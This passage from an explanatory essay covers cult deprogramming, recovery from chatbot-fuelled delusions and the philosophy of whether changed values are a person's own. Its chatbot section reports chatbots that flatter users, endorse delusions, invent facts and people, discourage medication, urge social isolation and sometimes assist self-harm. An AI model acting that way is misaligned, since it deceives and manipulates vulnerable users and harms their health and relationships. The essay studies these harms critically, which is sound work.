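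Successful deprogrammings could also hurt people. Some former members spent months drifting between their old and new ways of thinking, a state that counsellors call floating, and missed the security of the group. Levine argued that deprogramming works by convincing people that they never chose to join, and that this can leave them dependent on others for advice and anxious about whether they are choosing anything freely.

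Deprogramming could be used on people whom no group had harmed, and even on people who belonged to no religious group. In 1980, parents paid $27,000 to have their 35-year-old daughter, a San Francisco teacher, deprogrammed out of her left-wing politics. The deprogrammers handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks, but she kept her opinions. Galen Kelly, a deprogrammer who had claimed a success rate of 85%, kidnapped the wrong woman in 1992, according to Kent and Szimhart.

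Practitioners replied that most deprogrammings were much gentler than the famous ones, and that a few days of confinement were a lesser evil than years in a group that exploited its members. They also said that many of the people deprogrammed were glad of it. Margaret Singer reported that many former members in her therapy groups were grateful and had even been hoping for someone to intervene. This may well be true of them, but most had been deprogrammed, and people who resented it were unlikely to join her groups. The reassuring answers in Langone's survey came from the parents who had arranged the deprogrammings, and he didn't ask their children.

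Exit counselling avoids the worst of these harms because the person can leave. It may still strain a family, particularly if the person feels ambushed by relatives, and no one has measured how often that happens. There is no good evidence that force got more people out than conversation did, so the available figures don't justify the greater risks of force.

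## Helping someone leave a harmful relationship with a chatbot

Ruth can leave her chatbot by closing an app, while someone leaving a religious group could lose her home and most of her friends. Even so, some people find it very hard to leave a chatbot. Since 2025, doctors, journalists and researchers have described users who talked to a chatbot for weeks or months and came to believe that it was conscious, that they had made a great scientific discovery, or that nobody else understood them. Psychiatrists call such a belief a delusion if it stays fixed despite evidence against it. Ruth's worry about the water is far milder, but the chat logs or medical records that many of these people left give some evidence of how people get away from a chatbot.

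### How common these problems are

In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (abnormally high mood and energy) in any week, and another 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Platformer calculated that these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. Some people with psychosis or mania would be using ChatGPT in any week even if it had no effect on them, so these figures don't show that it made anyone ill.

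To look for harm from chatbots, researchers in Denmark searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot", including misspellings. They found relevant notes on 126 people. PsyPost reports that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, most often by making delusions worse. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, calls this the tip of the iceberg because the search could find only what staff had written down. He also says the study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm.

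The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that AI harmed them, has collected more detailed descriptions. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports from its website, about half from users and half from people who knew them. Clinicians judged that 102 reports clearly described delusions, and that the chatbot had endorsed the user's beliefs in 50 of those. Thirty-nine people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job. Four reports described a suicide. More than half of the users who wrote about themselves had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8% had previously been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Everyone had come to the website to report harm, so the numbers can't be used to estimate how often chatbots cause it.

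### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users, many of whom came from support groups. An AI model classified the messages and matched the majority view of human judges 78% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages flattered or agreed with the user, and 21% implied that the chatbot was conscious or had feelings. One user began by asking for career advice, as Ruth did, and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing.

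An agreeable chatbot will repeat a user's delusions, so finding delusions in both sides' messages doesn't show that the chatbot influenced the user. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared two statistical models of the 19 users' logs. In one, the chatbot could only echo the user. The other, in which it could also make the user's next messages more delusional, fitted the logs much better. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot had a weaker, longer-lasting effect on them. The largest accumulated effect was the chatbot's influence on itself. On average, its earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional.

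This is good evidence that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's, but it doesn't prove that they influence what the user says. Suppose a user sleeps less each night and sounds increasingly excited. The chatbot might respond to the excitement with something grandiose before he says anything delusional, and its message would then predict a delusion he would have developed anyway. Mehta and colleagues note that an experiment would be the best way to settle the question but would be unethical.

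### Illness, reinforcement and manipulation

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), a case report from the University of California, San Francisco, shows how hard it is to separate illness from the chatbot's influence. A 26-year-old medical professional who was taking a prescribed stimulant and had barely slept became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT, which encouraged her. Her delusions went away in hospital with antipsychotic medication. They returned three months later, after she had stopped that medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep on a trip, this time largely without the chatbot's encouragement.

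The second episode suggests that lost sleep and illness could bring on her delusions without a flattering chatbot. But she already had the idea about her brother from the first episode, so the second doesn't show that she would have formed it without the chatbot. Pierre and colleagues read her logs and concluded that the chatbot had helped the delusions form in the first episode.

In other cases the illness has a more obvious source. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who took psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine, then slept about five hours in six nights. ChatGPT told him he was "not lost in delusion" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he refused it. Shah and Morrin think drugs were the more likely cause of his mania. Even if they are right,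 the chatbot may have delayed his treatment. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) write in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long incorporated books, films and new technologies into their delusions, so a delusion about a chatbot may not have been caused by the chatbot.

The best signs of illness come from outside the conversations. Someone who hardly sleeps but has plenty of energy, or who has strange beliefs about things they never discussed with the chatbot, probably needs a doctor whatever the logs contain. Mutual reinforcement should appear in the logs as a pattern in which the user proposes something, the chatbot endorses it and the user returns with a bigger claim.

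Someone looking for manipulation has to examine the means the chatbot used. One user in Moore and colleagues' study showed a chatbot articles that contradicted his belief in AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the articles and persuaded him that he was in danger because of what he had discovered. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a publicised case in which a chatbot advised a man to stop his medication, take more ketamine and cut all his social ties. All three explanations can be true of one person, and an illness may make that person easier to manipulate.

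### How people got out

Nearly all recovery stories come from people who recovered and were willing to talk about it. Morrin and colleagues found a recovery in only 8 of the 185 reports, but that isn't a recovery rate, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about recovery. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. So the stories below can suggest what to try, but nobody knows how often the same approaches failed.

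Some people ran into a fact that contradicted the chatbot. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, 54, who went to a beach for a sunset date with a writer. Nobody came, because ChatGPT had made the writer up. She now believes ChatGPT drew her into a false reality. Ruth can do a similar test by asking the water company for the 1994 report.

Others recognised themselves in someone else's story. On WCBU radio (2026), a man called James recalled reading a New York Times article about Allan Brooks, who had been through a chatbot delusion. James said he realised within a few paragraphs that the same thing had happened to him. His friends had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply it had drawn him in. A stranger's story may be easier to accept than a relative's accusation because readers draw the conclusion themselves.

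A second chatbot can give a different opinion. Shah and Morrin's patient put the same prompt into another model and got a reply advising him to see a doctor. He doesn't say when he did this, so it may have played no part in his recovery. Asking the original chatbot is less promising, though at least one of the nine people interviewed for *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) tried to use the same chatbot to analyse the spiral.

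James and Brooks are now moderators in the Human Line's support group, which had about 200 members by January 2026. At first, members spent much of their time studying transcripts and learning how chatbots work, but they now concentrate on supporting one another (WAER, 2026). Members told Futurism's *Reality Check* that they had pulled several people back from a breakdown. This is plausible, but they are judging their own success, as the deprogrammers did.

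*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) gives the fullest account of treatment. A 19-year-old man with psychosis spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors switched him to monthly injections, explained in weekly sessions how chatbots come to agree with people, and helped him join a support group for social anxiety. He agreed to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short, supervised tasks. Over about three months he became less convinced of his delusions and complained that Noah had misled him. The injections may explain most of his improvement, because his stability closely followed how regularly he had them.

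### What a relative or clinician can do

**Urgent safety.** Someone who talks about suicide or violence, has hardly slept for several nights or has stopped essential medication needs medical help that day. Any argument about the chatbot can wait. The chatbot can't be relied on to suggest getting help. In the chat logs Moore and colleagues analyzed, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in only 56% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, and they encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%.

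**Keeping contact.** Noah's user called it "the only person that understands me", so he might have taken criticism of Noah as an attack on himself. His doctors avoided debating whether Noah was right and told him they were worried about the harm its advice had done to his health. Martin could similarly tell Ruth that he misses talking to her, which she can hardly dispute. No one has compared this approach with confrontation in such cases, but nothing in the exit-counselling record suggests that force would work better.

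**Reading the logs with consent.** Shah and Morrin learned what ChatGPT had said about the medication because their patient gave them a transcript, though they knew he might have had other chats they hadn't seen. Logs can help settle disagreements between a user and the family, which seem to be common. In Morrin and colleagues' data, 84% of the reports from relatives and friends mentioned isolation, compared with 31% of those from users, though the relatives may have been describing worse cases. If Martin read Ruth's chats secretly, he would give her a good reason to trust the chatbot more than him. If she decides to delete her history, as the 19-year-old did, she should save a copy first, because it may be the only evidence of what happened.

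**Reducing use.** Shah and Morrin's patient stopped at once, under a hospital care plan that specified "no ChatGPT", and improved within two weeks. The 19-year-old cut down. Both were also receiving other treatment, so we can't tell from their cases which method is better, or whether reducing use helped at all. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break made regular ChatGPT users less lonely, but the participants had volunteered for the break and weren't selected for having delusions.

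Sudden withdrawal can be dangerous for someone who thinks the chatbot is alive. Many of the users Moore and colleagues studied feared that a company would erase their chatbot, and some invented rituals to preserve its memory. One man believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and talked of killing its employees in revenge. His reaction was extreme, but if a family secretly deletes a companion, the user may feel that the family has killed someone. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also reports that problematic use, including symptoms of withdrawal, is associated with mental health symptoms, although this doesn't show which causes which.

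Stopping all use of the chatbot at once seems reasonable if it is encouraging violence, self-harm or the refusal of treatment, as does having someone stay with the person for the first few days. Otherwise, cutting down gradually is probably safer, especially if something else replaces the conversations. Ruth, for example, might start by taking family disagreements to a friend before taking them to the chatbot.

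**Outside checks.** A check works best when it tests one specific claim and the people involved agree beforehand on what would count against it. A user who thinks he has made a discovery in physics could send a one-page summary to a physicist. If he asks another chatbot, he should state the claim neutrally and leave out the earlier conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested current chatbots on conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed behaviours typical of those spirals.

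It also isn't enough for the second chatbot to be truthful. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) mathematically models a user who always adjusts his beliefs correctly to the evidence as he understands it. In the model, forcing a sycophantic chatbot to state only facts made delusions less likely but didn't prevent them. Outside checks are also less likely to work on a true delusion, which by definition resists contrary evidence, so trying them shouldn't delay treatment.

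### What companies have changed

OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and direct people to professional care. It has also added reminders to take a break during long sessions and sends sensitive conversations to safer models. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the company's test results for one update to GPT-5, as the share of replies that met its own standards:

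| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

These are large improvements, but software did the scoring. OpenAI also says it built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary conversations. The tests measure only what the chatbot writes, not whether any user slept better, gave up a delusion or saw more of their friends.

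Long conversations are harder to make safe, partly because a delusion may build up over weeks without any single message that looks alarming. OpenAI listed long conversations among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening, and has since developed safety summaries, which help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually. It says this work covers only self-harm and harm to others so far. OpenAI has also introduced Trusted Contact, which can alert someone the user has chosen that the user may need support. That could help a person who has stopped talking to his family, provided he set it up before he came to distrust them.

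### How to test a remedy

None of the recoveries described here comes from a controlled trial. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say they had to base their approach on general principles because there was no specific evidence on patients whom a chatbot had persuaded to stop treatment. Pierre and colleagues list "digital detoxes" among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

A trial could compare quitting a chatbot at once with quitting gradually. Researchers would recruit adults who wanted to quit and were in no immediate danger, and everyone would keep their usual care. A random half would stop on the first day. The others would cut their use by a quarter of its starting level each week, stopping in the fourth week. Since nobody knows which method is better, neither group would miss out on a treatment known to work.

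After two weeks, one group would have stopped using the chatbot, while the other would still be using it about half as much as before. Comparing the groups then would give some idea of whether stopping helps, and comparing them again after three and six months would show which method worked better. Interviewers who didn't know who was in which group would ask people how confident they were in the disputed belief, from 0 to 100, and about their sleep, mood and time with other people. They would also ask about suicidal thoughts every week, and an independent doctor could halt the trial.

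If the confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. It would need to recruit 250 people in total to allow for one in five dropping out. The researchers should try to follow up the dropouts, because people who have gone back to the chatbot may be the least likely to answer. But only people willing to stop would join such a trial, so it would provide little evidence about how to help someone who refuses.

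## Deciding what to restore when values have changed

Suppose Ruth has stopped using the chatbot and accepts that it invented the 1994 report. Tests can settle the question about the water, but not whether she should put her career ahead of her family. She says she prefers the person she is now, though the Ruth of last spring might have been dismayed by her. Each would judge the other by her own priorities, so asking which of them is right doesn't settle the disagreement.

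Philosophers have worked on the narrower question of when a value is a person's own. Most were writing about free will or moral responsibility, so their answers need some adapting before they can help a family.

### Whether she wants the value to move her

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. He imagines three drug addicts who are equally unable to resist the drug. The first hates his craving and always fights it, so he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The second never considers which of his desires he would like to win. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the third man takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped, because he has made the desire his own.

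Applied to Ruth, the argument runs:

1. A desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to be the one that moves her to act.
2. Ruth wholeheartedly wants her ambition to move her.
3. So her ambition is her own, however she came to have it.

In a passage that Cyr quotes in *Why Compatibilists Must Be Internalists*, Frankfurt writes that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, that person would be morally responsible for what she then did. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, he says, and it makes no difference whether another person arranged them.

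The main objection is that a manipulator can produce both a desire and the person's endorsement of it. Ruth's chatbot may have praised her work and told her that it takes courage to put yourself first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that a person's judgements about her own desires can be just as tainted as the desires. Asking whether she endorses her endorsement raises the same question again, with no obvious place to stop.

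Frankfurt replied that a person ends the regress when she commits herself decisively. Later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed to her being satisfied with her motives, without restlessness or resistance. This may end the regress, but the worry remains, because months of flattery can easily make someone feel decisive and satisfied.

The test is more useful when a person fails it. If Ruth answers work messages at midnight and hates herself for it, she resembles the first addict, and anyone can justify offering her help without a theory of autonomy. Martin should find out whether she feels this way before he argues with her.

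### Whether she would reject the value on learning its history

John Christman thinks a value's history matters. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the conditions Christman first proposed. A desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. She must also have been minimally rational and free of self-deception, with nothing inhibiting her self-reflection.

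Christman's 2009 version, which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*, is a retrospective test of whether the person would be alienated from a value after sustained reflection on how she acquired it. Christman defines being alienated as feeling and judging that the value can't be part of an acceptable story of her life.

The two versions can disagree about Ruth. If someone had shown her in July that the chatbot praised whatever plan she brought it, she might have closed the app, and her ambition might never have grown. By the first version, her ambition is suspect. But if she reads the same transcripts in November, she may wince at the flattery and still recognise the ambition as hers, which would pass the second. The second version is a better guide to what anyone should do now:

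1. A value is a person's own if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on its real history, provided nothing distorts her reflection.
2. Ruth has learned how the chatbot flattered her and still accepts her new priorities.
3. Nothing is distorting her reflection.
4. So her new priorities are her own.

The third premise is the hardest to establish. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman points out that conditioning could be so strong that a person would go on identifying with a desire after learning where it came from. His requirement that reflection be undistorted excludes such cases, but Martin still has to recognise one. He can't treat Ruth's continuing ambition as proof that her reflection is distorted, because that would repeat the circular reasoning of some theories of brainwashing. He needs signs he can check separately, such as whether she is sleeping, whether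 she still asks the chatbot about the decision, and whether relatives are putting pressure on her.

Quante adds that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation rules out autonomy. If mild discomfort is enough, hardly anyone is autonomous, because most people are uneasy about some of their own traits. If only deep alienation counts, Ruth could feel for years that something was wrong and still be considered autonomous.

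Christman also allows the reflection to be hypothetical, so an onlooker can work out what the person would conclude. It is risky for Martin to do this, because he is already sure what his sister would say if she were thinking clearly. Ruth can read the transcripts herself, so he should let her. Even then, her answer could be wrong. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman discusses the worry that tests like his assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that this worry is serious.

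### Values engineered overnight

Alfred Mele uses his best-known case to argue that endorsement isn't enough. Beth is one of the kindest people alive. Chuck enjoys killing people and trained himself over many years to feel no mercy. One night, while Beth sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, but leaves her memories alone. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection it fits everything she now values, so she kills him that afternoon. The next night the team puts her old values back.

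Mele's argument can be set out as follows:

1. When Beth kills George, she has the same values as Chuck and endorses them just as fully.
2. Chuck is morally responsible for his killings, but Beth is not responsible for hers.
3. So responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have her values.

Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, spells out when a history of this kind excuses someone for an action. Her old values must have ruled out even wanting to do it, and she must have been responsible for having those values. Recent manipulation that she didn't consent to must have changed them suddenly and radically. The new values must also leave her unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of other values that the manipulators implanted.

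Frankfurt would reject the second premise, because he sees no relevant difference between the psychologists and the ordinary causes that shape everyone. Cyr thinks Beth is responsible, but less so than Chuck, who had far more control over becoming what he is. Cyr's view is easier to accept than Frankfurt's, though many people will still feel that Beth isn't to blame at all.

The bigger problem for Martin is that Ruth is not much like Beth. Her priorities shifted over six months through conversations she took part in. She had always cared about her work, and in the example with questionnaire scores, her original answers about caring for her family didn't fall. Mele's conditions therefore don't excuse her, although this doesn't prove her new priorities are her own.

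Another of Mele's cases suggests that overnight interference doesn't always matter so much. Phil is a kind man who believes, for philosophical reasons, that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons secretly implant the opposite belief. The next morning he helps build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, and Mele doubts that most readers would deny him credit for it. The surgeons changed one belief and left Phil's kindness alone. Likewise, the closer Ruth's new priorities are to what she already cared about, the weaker the case for treating them as foreign to her.

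The second operation, which restores Beth's old values, bypasses her judgement as completely as the first, and she would probably have refused it if anyone had asked her that evening. If anything justifies it, the danger that she will kill again is a strong candidate. That reason doesn't apply to Ruth, who only wants a job in another city.

### Whether the earlier values deserve restoring

As a teenager, Beth was self-centred, petty and somewhat cruel, and she worked hard to become kind. Restoring her to a baseline recorded at 15 would undo one of the best things she ever did.

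Outside influences shaped Ruth's old values too. Christman points out that nobody is self-made, and that manipulation can shape a whole life and still leave it coherent. Suppose Ruth's mother praised her at the age of eight for looking after her little brother, and sulked whenever she stayed late at chess club. Her mother would have been rewarding her for pleasing behavior, much as training rewards a chatbot for pleasing answers. Friends and magazines would have influenced her as well. If an unchosen influence were enough to disqualify a value, it would disqualify Ruth's spring priorities along with her autumn ones.

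Christman's later view is less demanding. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks a person can be autonomous while living by deep commitments she has never questioned.

Ruth lived by the priorities in the baseline for years, among people who wanted different things from her, and she had time to learn what living by them required her to give up. The chatbot was a single source that mostly agreed with her. The spring record is therefore good evidence of what she might want after careful thought, but she isn't bound by it. Adults' values sometimes change permanently without any manipulation, and Ruth, who has just become head of her department, may have discovered that she likes running things.

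The decision is harder when deception has changed someone's values for the better. Imagine Daniel, who used to think that strangers' troubles were their own business. A charity's chatbot spent weeks telling him about Arthur, a lonely old man in a nearby hospice, and Daniel signed up as a volunteer. Arthur never existed. Two years later Daniel finds out and is furious with the charity, but he keeps volunteering. He thinks he used to be colder and doesn't want to be that way again. The charity owes him an apology, but it would be absurd to try to restore his indifference.

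Daniel's approval doesn't settle the matter by itself, because he is judging his compassion by the standards of a compassionate man. Beth also judged that she "finally sees the light about morality" on the day she killed George, when she had held her new values for less than a day and they left no room for mercy. But Daniel has more than approval to support his new value. He has spent two years with real patients, his reasons no longer depend on Arthur, and he kept the value after learning about the lie.

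Nearly everyone approves of visiting the dying, which also helps Daniel's case, but it shouldn't help much. If the chatbot had instead drawn him into a strict religious order and everything else were the same, he would have just as good a claim to stay.

### Four possible remedies

Restoring a person's old values can involve manipulating them again. If Ruth had recorded her values in the spring, a second chatbot might return her questionnaire scores to that baseline by convincing her that she is mediocre at her job. Restoration makes sense mainly when the person asks for it, as Frankfurt's first addict would.

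**Disclosing the influence and letting her decide** respects Ruth's judgement, but it may change less than people expect. In the experiment with AI writing assistants, telling people that the assistant was biased didn't reduce the shift in their attitudes. Ruth therefore needs time as well as information, because if she still prefers her career the day after she learns about the flattery, that is weak evidence that the preference is her own.

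**Removing only the continuing influence** might mean that Ruth stops using the chatbot or switches to a less agreeable one. This avoids having to decide which priorities are right, but it won't necessarily reverse the changes that have already happened, and she may lose something she found useful.

**Following instructions Ruth gave in advance** would be tempting if she had written in the spring, "If I ever want to put my job before the children, don't listen to me." Doctors face a similar problem with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they lose the ability to decide. Vogelstein, in *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, describes Jane, a proud and independent woman who asked not to be given life-saving treatment if she ever had severe dementia. Jane now has severe dementia, no longer holds the values behind her request, and seems happy.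 She also has an infection that antibiotics would easily cure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the main positions on what to do when a patient's earlier and current values conflict. Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes the patient formed while autonomous keep their authority. Rebecca Dresser objected that a decision made now can affect only the present and the future, so interests the patient no longer has shouldn't control it. Agnieszka Jaworska thinks present interests count as long as the patient can still value things, even if the patient needs help acting on those values.

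None of these positions implies that Ruth's wishes from last spring should override what she wants now. Even Dworkin's argument applies only to someone who has lost the capacity for autonomy, and Ruth hasn't. Vogelstein thinks that respecting autonomy means honouring only a person's present, competent desires. His opponent John Davis gives weight to former desires too, but accepts that conflicting present ones normally override them if the person is competent. Vogelstein and Davis disagree about Jane, but both would let Ruth decide.

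A better instruction would ask for a procedure, such as "If my priorities change a lot, show me this letter and ask me to wait a month before I do anything I can't reverse." Ruth could still tear up the letter, and she might be most likely to when she most needed it. But the letter gives Martin permission to raise the subject, and she would find it harder to call this meddling because she had asked for it.

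### Whether a remedy must be open about its means

One proposed rule is that a helper may use only methods they could openly describe to the person. It would forbid Martin from asking Ruth's friends to plant doubts about the new city, or from secretly instructing a chatbot to praise motherhood.

The best argument for the rule is that Martin would be treating Ruth as someone to manage if he broke it. Strawson, in *Freedom and Resentment*, contrasts ordinary relationships, in which people argue with and resent one another, with an "objective attitude" that sees someone as a thing "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". You can't really reason with a person while you are managing her. If Martin objects to the chatbot because it influenced Ruth without giving her reasons, he can't consistently influence her that way himself.

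Openness also lets Ruth correct his mistakes, for instance by telling him that she had begun to want a bigger job the week she was promoted. And it gives him some defence if critics accuse him, as they did exit counsellors, of replacing one indoctrination with another. Being open may make him only slightly less persuasive. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory, the AI remained about as persuasive, though that result concerns beliefs and not values.

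One objection is that the rule permits too much. A relative could announce a plan to make Ruth feel guilty every day until Ruth turns the job down, and then carry it out. The rule therefore needs a second condition, that Ruth can refuse the remedy without being punished.

Another objection is that the rule forbids too much. Suppose Martin invites Ruth to the school play, hoping it will remind her of what she would miss. He doesn't have to tell her this, because the rule requires only that he could, and the play would probably move her just as much if he did. The rule would forbid him to forge a sad letter from her daughter, because the letter would lose its effect if he told her what he had done.

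Emergencies are an exception. A family might reasonably keep a delusional man talking without mentioning that an ambulance is on its way. Strawson accepts that the objective attitude, in which we manage someone rather than reason with them, is appropriate when illness makes ordinary relationships impossible. But this only justifies keeping someone safe, not secretly changing a competent person's priorities, and the family should explain afterwards what they did.

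The rule seems right with these two qualifications. Its weakest word is "could", because Martin can easily imagine Ruth agreeing to almost anything he thinks is good for her, so he should tell her beforehand where possible.

### From disclosure to reassessment

**Disclosure.** A friend whom Ruth and Martin both trust goes through the transcripts with her. The friend shows her where the chatbot praised her plan, and how warmly it praised the opposite plan when Martin reran the conversations with her permission. The friend also explains what is still unknown, including how much of the change came from her promotion. Nobody asks her for a decision that day.

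Ruth agrees to a four-week pause, during which she won't discuss her career or her family with the chatbot, resign, or sell the house. If the job offer lapsed during the pause, she would lose the choice, so she asks the employer for more time and shortens the pause if they refuse. She talks to someone who made a similar move and to someone who turned one down. Martin keeps his opinion to himself.

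**Reassessment.** Ruth answers the values questionnaire at the end of the pause and again three months later. The scores are weak evidence, since even the rise in the earlier example was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. Her account and her behaviour matter more. The friend can ask whether she wants to be motivated by her ambition, whether she can accept it now that she knows how it grew, and how it fits with what she cared about before.

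The manipulation counts as undone when it no longer holds her priorities in place. Ruth should understand how the chatbot influenced her, and that influence should have ended. Her reasons should not depend on its flattery or its false claims. Whatever priorities she then has, she should have kept them for several months without anyone pressing her to. By this standard she doesn't have to return to her baseline, and returning to it isn't enough:

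| Three months later | Is the manipulation undone? |
|---|---|
| Ruth puts her family first again and can explain why | Yes |
| She takes the job for reasons that don't depend on the flattery | Yes, though her old priorities haven't returned |
| She turns the job down because Martin has made her ashamed | No, because his pressure has replaced the chatbot's |
| She wants to be rid of her ambition, but it still drives her | No, and she may want help |
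| She refuses to look at the transcripts | Nobody can tell |

The standard in the second row can miss manipulation that is thorough enough, because Ruth could pass every check with reasons the chatbot had given her. But a test strict enough to catch her would also let Martin overrule a sister who had simply changed her mind. When a competent adult's choice puts nobody in danger, wrongly leaving her alone is probably a smaller mistake than wrongly overruling her.

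Her husband and children may still have good reasons to object to the move, based on what she owes them. Those reasons would be just as strong if she had never spoken to a chatbot.
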